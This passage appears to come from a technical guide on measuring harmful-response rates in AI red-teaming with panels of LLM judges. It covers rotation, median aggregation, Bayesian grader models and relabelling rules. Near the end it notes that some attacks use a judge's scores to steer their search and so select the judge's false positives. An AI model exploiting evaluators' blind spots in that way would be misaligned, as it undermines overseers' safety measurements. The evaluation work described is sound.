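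Rotating the judges gives an unbiased estimate of the panel's average judged rate, which can still differ from the true rate. If five judges' rates average 9.25%, rotation gives an unbiased estimate of 9.25%, including any error the judges share. Removing that shared error requires human labels, and PPI++ can use them by treating the rotating panel as one judge. The evaluator can then use one judge per response on the judge-only set and average all five verdicts on each labelled response. A single rotated verdict and a five-verdict average have the same expected value, so the estimate stays unbiased, and averaging reduces noise on the small labelled set, where it helps most.

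### Replacing the average with a median

A judge sometimes fails completely, for instance by returning text that the evaluator's code can't read and records as a zero. Acharya and colleagues found such failures in 0.6% of cases on one benchmark of answer quality and 3.4% on another, with a rate of 33% for the smallest judge. Extreme scores can distort an average, and if scores are unbounded, a single faulty judge can move it by any amount, however large the panel.

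RoPoLL replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. In the experiments, judges scored answers on several qualities at once, and some of their scores were deliberately replaced with bad ones. When 30% of the scores were random extremes, a panel of three small models had an error of 1.18 on a five-point scale with RoPoLL and about 1.45 with the average. With no added corruption, RoPoLL's error was up to 6.4% higher than the average's. The average was also slightly better when the added errors were unbiased noise.

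The guarantees assume that working judges are right on average and that faulty ones are a minority. A mistake shared by most of the panel breaks both assumptions. There is also less to gain with yes-or-no verdicts, because a faulty verdict can be off by at most 1. For an odd number of judges, the geometric median of these verdicts is the majority vote.

Voting changes the expected rate, as it did for repeated verdicts from one judge. Suppose nine judges vote independently with the probabilities in the running example. The majority would almost never flag plainly harmless responses, but it would flag 71% of borderline ones, compared with 59% for a single judge. The reported rate would be 8.6%, still far above 5%.

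### Modelling the graders

*Skewed Score* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes estimating the judges' behaviour and the tested models' results together with a Bayesian generalized linear model. For yes-or-no verdicts, the log-odds of "harmful" are modelled as a sum of effects, for example one for the tested model, one for the grader and one for the length of the response. Further terms account for graders that treat particular models differently, such as by favouring their own answers. The method gives a probability distribution for each effect, so the evaluator can see how much stricter a judge is than human graders and how uncertain that difference is.

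The statistical model can also be hierarchical, which means it treats the tested models or graders as members of a group and pulls the estimates for poorly measured members toward the group's average. This is a compromise between sharing error rates and estimating each one from scratch. Suppose a judge's false positive rate across earlier models had a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The evaluator labels 100 harmless responses from a new model and finds that the judge flagged 8.

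Under a simple normal approximation, the combined estimate of the false positive rate is 5.7%, with a standard error of 1.3 points. Correcting a judged rate of 12.1% with this estimate and the known sensitivity of 90% gives a harmful rate of 7.6%, with an interval from about 4.7% to 10.5%. This is only a little closer to the true 5% than the shared correction's 8.35%, but the interval is wide enough to include the true rate.

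The examples in *Skewed Score* all use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how accurate it is on real judges. The statistical model also can't detect an error common to all the graders. If none of the graders is human, a grader effect measures only how strict one judge is compared with the others. Measuring how a judge's error changes with the tested model requires human labels on responses from each tested model.

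### What to label again

A human label is tied only to a response, while a judge's verdict is also tied to the judge and its instructions. The evaluator therefore has to redo different work depending on whether the response, the judge or the instructions have changed.

| Change | New human labels | New verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Different tested model, or a retrained one | Yes, on a random sample of its responses | On all new responses |
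| Different attack or set of prompts | Yes, on a random sample of the new responses | On all new responses |
| Different judge, judge prompt, temperature or panel | No | On the labelled responses and the judge-only set |
| Different definition of harm | Yes, on all labelled responses | On everything, if the judge's instructions change too |

Replacing the judge takes little extra work because, as Fiedler notes, the new judge can grade the responses that people have already labelled. The same is true when a company updates a hosted judge model without changing its name. However, an evaluator who used those labels to choose or tune the new judge needs fresh labels for the estimate.

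When a reported rate combines several attacks, the labelled sample should contain them in the same proportions, or the evaluator should estimate each attack's rate separately and weight the results. Some attacks use a judge's scores to guide their search and keep the responses that score highest. This favours the judge's false positives, so labels from a random sample of all attempts would understate the error among the selected responses. The labels should come from the selected responses instead. Grading these responses with a judge that was not used in the search also helps, although the new judge may share some of the old one's mistakes.
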